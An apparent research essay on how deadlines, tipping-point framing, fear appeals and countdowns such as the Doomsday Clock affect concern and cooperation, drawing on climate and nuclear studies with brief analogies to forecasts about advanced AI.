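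People who saw the steepening line rated abrupt change about three-quarters of a point more likely, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the straight one. But they did not see climate change as a greater risk or feel less able to do something about it. People who read either forecast, gradual or abrupt, offered environmental groups about €7 more of a possible €50 prize than people who had read nothing. So reading a forecast may have made people more generous, but including a tipping point made no difference.

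The two experiments are easy to reconcile. After exclusions, the German one had about 95 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. It would have needed about 800 per group to have the same chance of detecting the Norwegian effect of 0.14. Its participants were also mostly women and graduates who already took climate change very seriously, which left little room for their concern to rise.

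Neither experiment included information about when a tipping point might arrive. Both tested whether abrupt or irreversible change sounds worse to people than gradual change, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a campaigner named a year for the threshold.

### The dispute over the phrase

Kopp and colleagues accept that ice sheets and ocean currents could change drastically, but they object to grouping such changes under the label "tipping point" and using it to create urgency. They argue that the label covers things as different as the AMOC, electric cars and food waste, and that it suggests precision about thresholds whose positions are very uncertain.

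Their political argument is that governments usually act after an event that people recognize as a crisis, such as a flood or a heatwave, and that people are unlikely to recognize a tipping point as one. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. His group also asks what a government would do differently if it knew a tipping point was near. For most tipping points, the only proposals beyond cutting emissions faster are emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

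Kopp and colleagues also worry that people mistake the 1.5 °C benchmark for a physical threshold. They cite interviews and surveys showing that this confusion was common among participants in the 2017 international climate negotiations. Someone who believes catastrophe begins at 1.5 °C may support risky emergency measures to stay below it, give up once the world passes it, or stop trusting scientists if nothing dramatic happens.

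Tim Lenton, who did much to establish the concept, told Grist that the paper misrepresented his colleagues' efforts to clarify it and could give readers the false impression that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. Abrams and colleagues, who include Lenton, have since replied more fully to the charge of vagueness. They call a change that lacks any of their three properties an important transition but not a tipping point, which would exclude some of the looser uses that Kopp's group objects to.

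Researchers also disagree about policy. Global Tipping Points, an international research project, says in its 2025 report that the world could cross up to five tipping points between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming. It argues that speeding up existing climate policy will not be enough, and that the effects of crossing these points will require a new approach to governance. Kopp and colleagues would rather plan for severe outcomes of unknown likelihood, whether or not those outcomes fit a definition of tipping.

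Neither side of the debate about communication has much evidence. Lenton relies on personal experience, and the two experiments suggest at most a small gain in concern. Kopp and colleagues present the idea that tipping points encourage despair as a hypothesis to test, and the German experiment found no sign of it. A British survey that Kopp and colleagues cite found that people were more doubtful that society's responses would work against tipping points than against climate change in general, but it did not show that the phrase caused the doubt.

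Their strongest point is that people confuse tipping points with the 1.5 °C limit, because even specialists make that mistake. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a paper on the kind of cooperation game described below, presents climate policy as either succeeding or failing to stay below 1.5 °C. According to Scientific American, Kopp's group agrees that the phrase "tipping points" can still be useful in public messages if scientists are clearer about definitions and uncertainties.

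### How a known threshold changes the game

Cutting emissions costs the country that does it, while every country shares the benefit, so each is tempted to free-ride, or let the others pay. A threshold can change that incentive, even if it doesn't frighten anyone, if cutting slightly too little to avoid crossing it would be disastrous.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed to study this. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which has to reach €120 by the end. If it does, the players keep the money they did not contribute, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it does not, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

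A player who gives €2 every round ends with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player ends with an average of €4 in the 90% version, €20 in the 50% version and €36 in the 10% version. Reaching the target therefore leaves players better off on average only when disaster is very likely.

Suppose that in the 90% version, four players give €20 each, one gives €30 and one gives €10. The fund reaches €120, and the players keep €20, €10 and €30 respectively. The player who gave least keeps the most, so players are tempted to give less. But if the player who gave €30 gives €28 instead, the fund stops at €118. The group still holds €122 but can expect to keep only a tenth of it, about €12. If nobody had given anything, the group could have expected to keep €24, a tenth of the original €240.

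Even in the 90% version, only about half the groups reached the target, although they knew how much they needed and by when. Groups often missed it by a small margin, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out is the worst possible result.

Part of the explanation is that a group can reach the threshold, but its members can also act sensibly and miss it. Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, point out that this game has many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. If the others give nothing, one player's €40 is not enough to reach the threshold, so players have reason to contribute only if they believe enough of the others will too.

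### Why uncertainty about the threshold brings back free-riding

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed a version of the game that shows how knowing the threshold affects players. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the payoffs in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of ten players has €20 in savings and €11 to spend on chips, and can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, every player loses €15. Players first propose a group total and pledge an amount, neither of which is binding, and then buy chips once.

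Without a threshold, the players would face an ordinary free-rider problem. A selfish player would have no reason to buy even a cheap chip, because it costs ten cents and returns five to the buyer, although it returns fifty to the group as a whole.

Suppose instead that the threshold is exactly 150 chips, and that every player buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Each spends €6, has €5 of spending money left, collects €7.50 from the group's 150 chips and keeps the €20 in savings, for a total of €32.50. A player who buys nothing while the others buy their 15 saves €6 but cuts the group's total to 135 and ends with €22.75, so meeting the threshold is an equilibrium.

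Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, and it leaves each player with €16. One player can buy at most 20 chips, so nobody can reach 150 alone. The players now face a coordination problem, because nobody has a reason to cheat once they trust the rest to pay.

Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Each additional chip within that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk (1% of €15) and the usual €0.05. The group can buy only 100 cheap chips, so each chip in the range costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would do best to buy all 200, but each player would rather someone else paid.

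More generally, if the range is W chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/W + €0.05 to its buyer. That is more than €1 only if W is less than about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges narrower and wider than this, with ten groups in each version.

| Where the threshold lies | Value of a decisive or extra chip to its buyer | Price of an expensive chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
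| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | €1.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €1.00 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €1.00 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation failed exactly where the arithmetic predicts it would. With only ten groups per version, the difference between eight successes and four could easily be chance. The difference between four successes in ten groups at the narrow range and none in thirty at the wider ones is much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce it less than once in 400 experiments.

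Hurlstone and colleagues also report that in several of these experiments, players who knew the threshold paid about as much as they had proposed and pledged. Players who did not know it pledged less than they had proposed, then paid less than they had pledged. Still, players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so the games do not support telling people that climate change has no thresholds.

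They do show a drawback of the message that Kopp and colleagues recommend, that every fraction of a degree matters. This message is more accurate than presenting 1.5 °C as a cliff edge, but a danger that grows gradually resembles a very wide range of possible thresholds, in which each contribution helps everyone a little but benefits the contributor too little to be worth making for that person alone. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, likewise conclude that the shape of the curve linking contributions to risk can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

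### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists might estimate a threshold more precisely as it approaches, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information partway through could help groups that had started out uncertain. They assigned 240 people to groups of six, gave each person $40 and let them contribute over ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. In three of the four versions, players initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In two of these, they unexpectedly received a narrower range in the sixth round, $84–156 in one and $108–132 in the other.

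The wider update did not do enough to restore cooperation. The narrower one increased contributions and made disaster less common, though not reliably.

A rough calculation suggests why even the better update had a limited effect. A player who gives c dollars in total, in a group with probability p of reaching the threshold, can expect to keep (40 − c) × (0.1 + 0.9p). If all six players are self-interested, share the cost equally and treat the game as a single decision, they stop giving once p reaches about 5% with the original range, 21% with the wider update and 69% with the narrower one. So players might rationally accept a substantial risk of missing the threshold even if they received the narrower range at the start. In the experiment, they received it halfway through, when some groups had already fallen behind.

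Real warnings would probably be less clear. Scientists look for statistical signs that a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances, which may mean it is close to tipping. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, argue that these signs have other possible explanations. A government that did not want to pay could cite one of those explanations.

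### Not knowing how bad, or when

Uncertainty about how much damage crossing a threshold would cause is less of an obstacle to cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player who drops out saves at most about €5. If the threshold is known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even the smallest loss is enough to deter players from dropping out. In their 2012 experiments, cooperation collapsed when the threshold's position was uncertain, but not when only the size of the loss was. Cooperation can still fail if the damage is small or unlikely enough to be worth risking, as the 10% version of Milinski's game shows.

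Uncertainty about when time will run out has a different effect again, and it is the kind closest to an AI timeline. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated Milinski's 90% version without mentioning climate change. The target was always 120 units of experimental money. Twelve groups knew the game would last ten rounds. For another 14, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after the eighth round and after each later round. For another 15, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after the sixth round and after each later round. All the players knew the average length was ten rounds.

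A group that planned for the average and aimed to reach the target in the tenth round would have run out of time in 56% of games with the smaller uncertainty and 59% with the larger. To be safe, groups had to collect 15 units per round with the smaller uncertainty and 20 with the larger, instead of 12. Players responded by giving more in the first five rounds when the end was less certain.

Earlier giving did not bring more success. More than 65% of groups reached the target when they knew when the game would end. About as many did when the end was slightly uncertain, and fewer did when it was more uncertain. That drop is itself uncertain because there were so few groups, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no significant change in success in a model they fitted to the players' behaviour. Contributions also became less equal under uncertainty, with more people giving well above or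 below half their money. In the successful groups with an uncertain end, players tended to give more after others had given more.

If this holds outside the laboratory, a fixed date may encourage people to wait. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that theoretical models predict such delay if everyone knows when disaster will strike. An honest range of dates could bring action forward, provided that people notice the early end of the range and trust one another enough to act first. But the players in their experiment knew exactly how much they had to contribute and could see when they had done it. People preparing for advanced AI have an uncertain date and no agreed target.

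An interim target may reduce delay. In another experiment by Milinski's group, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, players also had to reach a smaller total by the middle of the game. Contributions rose towards that point, fell sharply and then rose again, and groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. A milestone such as 2030 could be followed by a similar slump, even if it helps overall.

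### Whether a false threshold would help

These results have the uncomfortable implication that, if groups cooperate when they know the threshold, announcing a precise number might do good even though scientists do not know the real one.

The payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg's game seem to support this. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and a trusted body says it is 150. If nobody believes the announcement, selfish players buy nothing and end with €16 each. If everyone believes it and buys 15 chips, they avoid the loss half the time and end with €25 each on average. The false number leaves them much better off than buying nothing, although they would get €30 each if together they bought all 200 chips.

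The players would not have to be sure that the announced number is right. Suppose a player expects the others to buy their 15 chips and thinks the number may be right, but otherwise still considers every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. If that player puts the chance that the number is right at about 28% or higher, buying all 15 chips is at least as good as leaving out the five expensive ones.

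The calculation assumes that everyone expects everyone else to believe the number and pay. This is easy in the laboratory, because the experimenter states the threshold and then pays people according to it. Governments have their own advisers, and those facing the highest costs have a reason to prefer a later or higher threshold. The uncertainty would give them plenty of room to argue for one. In the 140-to-160 version, a range of about 7% either side of the middle was enough to make all ten groups fail. The range for the AMOC is much wider, from 65% below the central estimate to 100% above it.

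The 1.5 °C target may be the closest thing to a real test. Many negotiators confused it with a tipping point in 2017, but global emissions have remained close to their record. This is weak evidence, because confusing two ideas in an interview is different from basing a national budget on one of them, and nobody knows what emissions would have been without the target. Still, it doesn't support the hope that a precise number will produce cooperation by itself. People might also cross an invented threshold, see nothing happen and ignore the next warning, a risk that a single-round game leaves out.

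The neutral version by Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggests that the logic of the games extends beyond climate change, but it applies only to dangers with a similar structure. In the games, when one player gave too little, another could make up the difference. If a single government can start a nuclear war, or a single developer can build a dangerous AI system, extra restraint by the others may not compensate. A known threshold might still help governments or developers agree on where to stop, but each would need a way to check that the others had stopped too.

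Governments can also create a precise threshold honestly, by agreeing on a target and attaching a penalty to missing it, such as a fine or a tariff. Nobody then has to estimate where the consequences begin. But governments would have to penalize one another, whereas in these games the experimenter always collects the losses.

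## Fear, efficacy and the belief that it is too late

Critics often say that deadlines paralyse people. This combines three claims: deadlines make people anxious, people then conclude it is too late, and those who think so stop acting. Any of these could be true without the next. Anxiety may lead someone to do more, and a person who thinks it is too late to keep warming below 1.5 °C may still campaign to keep it below 2 °C.

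There is good evidence that messages meant to frighten people do frighten them, but little that a deadline makes people fatalistic. The evidence that fatalism reduces action is mostly indirect.

### How a threat leads to action or avoidance

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into taking a precaution. The main theory of when this works is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). They ignore the message if the threat seems minor. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

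Frightened people who are confident they can avoid the danger try to control it, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who see no way to avoid it try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, which applies the model to college students, lists avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the danger as examples. A more frightening message should therefore help when efficacy is high, and be useless or harmful when it is low.

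A deadline can raise perceived susceptibility by placing the danger within the reader's lifetime. It may also raise perceived efficacy, because "halve emissions by 2030" is a more definite task than "stop climate change", but only if people think there is enough time left to do it.

If emissions had to halve by 2030, they would have to fall by 5.6% a year starting in 2018, but by about 16% a year starting in 2026. Someone could reasonably find the first rate demanding and the second absurd. Under Witte's model, the same date could therefore prompt action when campaigners first announce it and avoidance a few years later. Giving the time left instead of the date might also prompt either response, because it makes the wait feel shorter and so seems to leave less time to act. Tetik and Faro did not measure efficacy, so this is untested.

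### What experiments on fear appeals found

Health organisations disagree about whether to frighten people into healthier behaviour. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the technique, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective. The largest attempt to settle the question is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and compared those who saw a fear appeal with those who saw a milder one or none.

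| What Tannenbaum and colleagues compared | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
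| Very frightening against moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

The outcomes combine attitudes, intentions and behaviour. An effect of 0.29 means that a random person who saw the fear appeal has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the comparison group.

These results count against the idea that fear usually paralyses people. Fear appeals without an efficacy statement still worked, though about half as well, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although 21 samples are too few to rule out a modest difference either way.

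The comparison of messages with and without efficacy statements is less reliable than it looks because the messages come from different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. *Threatening communication* describes a stricter meta-analysis, which included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In these experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and higher efficacy changed it only when the threat was strong (by 0.71).

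This result fits Witte's model better than the larger analysis does. The two analyses are compatible if threat alone can shift attitudes and intentions but rarely gets people to act. Neither analysis found clear evidence that threat without efficacy does harm, though with only six studies a small harmful effect could easily go undetected.

The evidence on behaviour is generally weak in this literature. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 papers, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the papers recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Fear may not lead people to any particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argued that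 knowing someone is afraid is not enough to predict whether they will sell their shares, check the forecast or run.

These findings are also hard to apply to global risks. The experiments mostly concerned personal health and safety, such as smoking, drinking, driving, cancer screening and dental care, with one category for the environment and society. A bicycle helmet protects its wearer whatever other people do, but someone may feel able to vote for a carbon tax (high self-efficacy) and still doubt that it will change the climate (low response efficacy). Cutting emissions also takes decades of repeated effort, and fear appeals had half as much effect on repeated actions as on one-time ones.

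Messages that stressed both the severity of a danger and people's personal risk had a reliable effect on behaviour, while those that stressed only severity did not. This is more encouraging for people who use deadlines, because a date might supply the sense of personal risk that a description of distant catastrophe lacks.

### Whether deadlines make people anxious

Messages designed to frighten people generally do frighten them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, people who saw the fear appeal reported one standard deviation more fear than the comparison group, which is a very large effect.

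There is much less evidence about deadlines. The experiments on "12 years" and on job-replacing AI suggest that a warning can raise concern, but not that giving a date raises it further.

They also took place in a country where people are fairly calm about climate change. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, whose study appears below, cite an international survey that found particularly high anxiety about climate change in the Philippines and India and lower anxiety in Britain and the United States. A deadline might therefore distress teenagers in the Philippines even if it only mildly concerns American adults.

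### Whether people conclude that it is too late

Fatalism about the climate is usually called "doomism", which *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) defines as the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable. The paper describes an experiment in which 1,542 Americans who believed in climate change each read a short article that called it a cliff edge, a minefield or simply an issue. The 1,201 who passed an attention check then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 6.

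When asked how urgent it was for the country to reduce its energy use, 96% of them gave one of the top three answers. When asked how likely the United States was to avoid the worst-case scenario, 58% gave one of the bottom three, and 51% did so when asked whether their own actions could help. The study counted people as doomist if they scored high on urgency and low on either of the other questions. Since 96% scored high on urgency and 58% scored low on the country's chances, at least 54% must have met the definition.

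That figure greatly overestimates how many people think it is too late. Someone who believes the government could prevent catastrophe but probably won't counts as a doomist under this definition, and so does someone who expects new laws to solve the problem but sees no point in cycling to work. Neither thinks that all action is futile. The sample also excluded people who do not believe in climate change. The paper cites other US surveys in which 38 to 40% of people were optimistic about addressing the problem, but people who are pessimistic do not necessarily think that nothing more can be done.

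*Navigating the climate change minefield* also cites two surveys as evidence that doomism is now more common than denial. In one, more people opposed climate action because they thought it was hopeless than because they doubted the problem. In the other, more people thought humans could not fix global warming than denied that it was happening. These comparisons do not show that doomism is widespread, since both groups could be small.

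The experiment does not suggest that alarming language creates doomism. Compared with the plain article, both the cliff-edge and minefield metaphors made people more hopeful that the country could avoid the worst case, but only when the text showed people taking action. Neither metaphor changed people's belief that their own actions could help. A cliff edge resembles a deadline because everything changes at one point, whereas the danger in a minefield grows with every step, so critics might expect the cliff edge to make people more fatalistic. Every version mentioned the US target of net zero emissions by 2050, so the experiment cannot show the effect of adding a date.

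Other experiments had similar results. The "12 years" article raised readers' confidence that they could help, and the German forecast of tipping points did not lower it. The best contrary evidence is a correlation in the metaphor experiment, where people who felt more urgency were also more likely to doubt that the country would avoid the worst case. However, only 48 participants reported low urgency, and people who know more about the problem could have good reasons for both the urgency and the doubt.

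Fatalism could also spread through the news without any single article having much effect. In *Framing the climate crisis*, Merry and Mattingly used software to look for dread and fatalism in how journalists and environmental groups presented IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022. They found only limited changes in tone and content, although the reports had become increasingly dire. They interpret this as a sign that the political system under-reacts to new information. It is also some evidence against the idea that coverage of climate science has grown steadily more hopeless. But software that measures the tone of whole articles may miss the effect of a widely repeated headline such as "12 years", which contains no gloomy words.

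Each of these experiments tested a single message, and any deadlines in them were still in the future. None tested the most obvious way a deadline could produce fatalism, when people believe it and then see it pass. Someone who accepted in 2018 that the world had 12 years left to act could logically conclude in 2031 that it was too late.

### Whether gloom and fatalism reduce action

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of gloomy climate messages. The study tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was an illustrated "doom and gloom" text warning readers that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

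The gloomy text increased willingness to share a post about climate change by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The post recommended eating less meat and dairy, so people were evidently still willing to pass on advice after reading the gloomy text. The text did not lower average support for climate policy, but it did lower support among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. None of the 11 interventions had a large effect on policy support. The most effective, writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, raised support by 2.6 points out of 100.

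Vlasceanu and colleagues also offered participants a tedious task that would fund tree planting. They could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one, and the researchers paid to plant one tree for each page completed. People completed 5.2 pages on average. No intervention raised that number, and the gloomy text appeared to lower it.

Despair is one possible explanation, but three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting: the letter to a child, an appeal to work together, and an exercise that made the effects of climate change feel closer. The first two hardly suggest that the situation is hopeless. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Some of the reductions remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, and they consider both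 explanations possible.

The gloomy text gave no deadline, but another of the 11 interventions came close to giving one. It asked people to imagine themselves in 2030, when it would be clear whether the world could still stay below 2 °C of warming, and to write a letter telling their present selves what to do. This increased support for climate policy, mainly among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. The exercise should work under Witte's model because it combines a near date with an invitation to act. However, how much the date contributed is unknown because there was no version without it.

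If hopelessness reduces support for policy, sufficiently bad forecasts should reduce it too. In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) showed each of 3,019 Spaniards one of six projections for 2100, chosen at random. The projections ranged from 1.5 °C of warming with 15% more extreme weather events to 4 °C with 200% more. The projection people saw did not significantly change their support for public spending on climate policies or their willingness to pay higher taxes for them. In a second experiment, with 3,997 people, the researchers kept warming at 2.5 °C and varied the disaster mentioned. Mentioning floods, heatwaves or torrential rain made no difference, and the results for wildfires and droughts were inconsistent.

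The catastrophic forecast neither moved people to act nor made them give up. This may be because 2100 lies beyond most participants' lifetimes, and the same forecast for 2040 could have had a different effect.

### Fear and dread

A British study links hopelessness to opinion more directly. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 people to rate how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 100. With the other nine emotions held equal, people one standard deviation higher on fear supported climate policies 0.20 standard deviations more, while people one standard deviation higher on dread supported them 0.24 standard deviations less. Neither emotion predicted how many pages people completed in the same tree-planting task.

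The university's press release, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), describes dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, which may leave people feeling powerless. Dread in that sense would be close to fatalism. But participants rated only the word "dread", without that definition, and they also rated how helpless they felt. If powerlessness explained why dread went with lower support, helplessness should have gone with lower support too. It went with slightly higher support, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

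Another problem is that Gradidge and colleagues measured emotions at the end, after participants had given their views on policy and decided how long to work on the trees. The participants came from the 63-country project, so each had also already gone through one of the 11 interventions or the control condition. The question was about how they felt at that moment, not about the climate. The study can therefore show that people who reported more dread tended to support climate policies less, but not that dread changed their opinions or that a deadline would have made them feel it.

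Even the correlation may be a fluke. With ten emotions and three outcomes, there were 30 possible links to test, and one or two would normally pass the usual test of significance by luck. A common correction for testing ten emotions at once requires a result that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time, and neither fear (3.2%) nor dread (1%) met that threshold.

If the result is real, campaigners would still find it hard to use. Gradidge and colleagues advise them to evoke fear without dread, but people who feel one usually feel the other. By these estimates, if a message raised both by one standard deviation, their opposing effects on support would nearly cancel out.

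None of these studies establishes that believing it is too late causes people to do less. The claim is plausible, since few people work hard at something they consider futile, and the six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy support a version of it for health. But in the surveys where opponents of climate action call it hopeless, their opposition may be the cause of that view rather than the result. Someone who does not want to pay a carbon tax may say it is too late because that seems more respectable than objecting to the cost.

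### Fatalism about AI

None of the experiments on fear and fatalism described here concerned AI, and Witte's model gives reasons to expect both more and less fatalism about AI than about climate change. Most people can do very little about when AI surpasses human researchers, and a forecast of that date includes no partial gain comparable to avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming. But only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so people might think regulation is more likely to work than an agreement to change the whole world's energy supply.

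About 35% of respondents to the Swedish survey described earlier thought AI would at some point lead to superintelligence beyond human control. That figure is a rough upper limit on one kind of fatalism, because some of these respondents may have thought governments could still prevent it, just as many people who expect the United States to fail on climate change think it could succeed. Measuring fatalism would require asking people separately whether they expect the outcome and whether anyone could still stop it.

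## Nuclear warnings and the Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known countdown to a technological disaster. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, publishes it. In January 2026 the magazine's board set the hands at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever. The Clock attracts attention, but there is little evidence that it changes opinion or policy.

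### How the board sets the hands

Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, drew the clock for a magazine cover and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it "looked good to my eye". The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then moved them when he saw fit until his death in 1973. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts now meets twice a year, consults colleagues and a panel of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and announces the time in late January.

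The board sets the clock by judgement, without a formula. Rachel Bronson, a former head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told The Walrus for its article *The Doomsday Clock* that the time does not come from feeding data into a computer. Board members look at figures such as the number of warheads and the level of carbon dioxide, and consider whether governments are keeping their agreements. The main changes to the clock appear below, with reasons from the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

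| Year | Time before midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First cover design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending atmospheric nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Treaty making deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
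| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change considered for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate risks, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers and the collapse of cooperation |

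The Doomsday Clock's hands have moved 27 times. Eight of those moves were away from midnight, and only one of the eight came after 1991. AI first appeared in the Clock's statements as one of several "disruptive technologies" and now has a prominent place in them. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's board warns that AI could make military decisions more dangerous, spread disinformation and help people design new pathogens.

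The board switched from minutes to seconds in 2020. The Associated Press, in *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026), attributes this to rapid global changes, but the board also had little room left to move the hands, since two more one-minute steps from the 2018 setting would have brought them to midnight. The hands moved four minutes in 1949 because of the Soviet bomb, but only one second in response to the events of 2024. The Bulletin said that even one second should be read as a sign of extreme danger, so the public cannot tell from the clock whether a year was slightly worse or much worse.

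### A countdown that cannot miss its date

Responding to common objections in *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin for ten years, wrote that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and compared the board to a doctor making a diagnosis. Her predecessors were sometimes less careful. In 1949 the Bulletin wrote, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near", but by 1953 it warned that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" remained before atomic explosions struck midnight for Western civilization.

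The Clock also reacts slowly. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and the next year Rabinowitch moved it back to twelve. He said he meant it to show basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. Benedict says the Clock did not move during the crisis because too little was known at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein gave Inverse the simpler explanation that "one guy" was in charge of setting it.

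Since the Clock names no date, a year without nuclear war cannot prove it wrong, and one such year should not count for much as evidence. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1947, the chance of avoiding one for the following 79 years would have been about 45%. At 5% a year, it would have been less than 2%. The absence of nuclear war over that period is therefore good evidence against a high, constant risk but hardly any evidence against a low one. The board has never said what annual risk 85 seconds stands for, so nobody can use this record to check the Clock.

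The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow gave a nuclear warning that could be checked. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, he said that without restraint there would be no agreement on tests, the arms race would accelerate, and China and several other states would have bombs within six years. He continued, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this "not a risk but a certainty".

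Snow argued for arms control, although others have used dated threats to argue for rearmament. He accepted the risks of disarmament because he believed a sane person prefers a risk to a certain disaster. If he had called nuclear explosions merely likely, he would have had to compare the two risks.

He argued that if enough countries built enough bombs, some would eventually explode through accident, folly or madness. That was a reasonable inference, but he needed much more evidence to be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, which implies a risk of about 37% a year. At 2% a year, which would still be alarming, the chance over ten years is 18%, and it takes more than two centuries to reach 99%.

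By the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident. The political scientist John Mueller included Snow's prediction in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), his history of exaggerated nuclear fears. In Snow's defence, his forecast was conditional, and the superpowers did reach an agreement on tests in 1963. But the agreement allowed underground tests, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the arms race went on. Snow had not said how much restraint would be enough, so people can disagree about whether governments took his advice.

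### What the Clock has been shown to do

The Clock gets regular news coverage, but this shows only that editors find the Clock interesting. *Setting the Doomsday Clock* (Smith, 2015) describes dozens of reporters at that year's announcement in Washington, and news agencies still cover the announcement every January.

Benedict goes further, writing that the world has avoided catastrophe because national leaders "have so far heeded warnings". Leaders did negotiate treaties, but there is little evidence that the Clock persuaded them to. The timing of its moves cannot settle the matter, because the board moves the hands in response to events, as it did after the test ban in 1963. The board also wrote in its 2026 statement that the major powers had become more aggressive after the previous year's warning instead of heeding it. They might have behaved still worse without the warning, but that is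 impossible to tell from the Clock.

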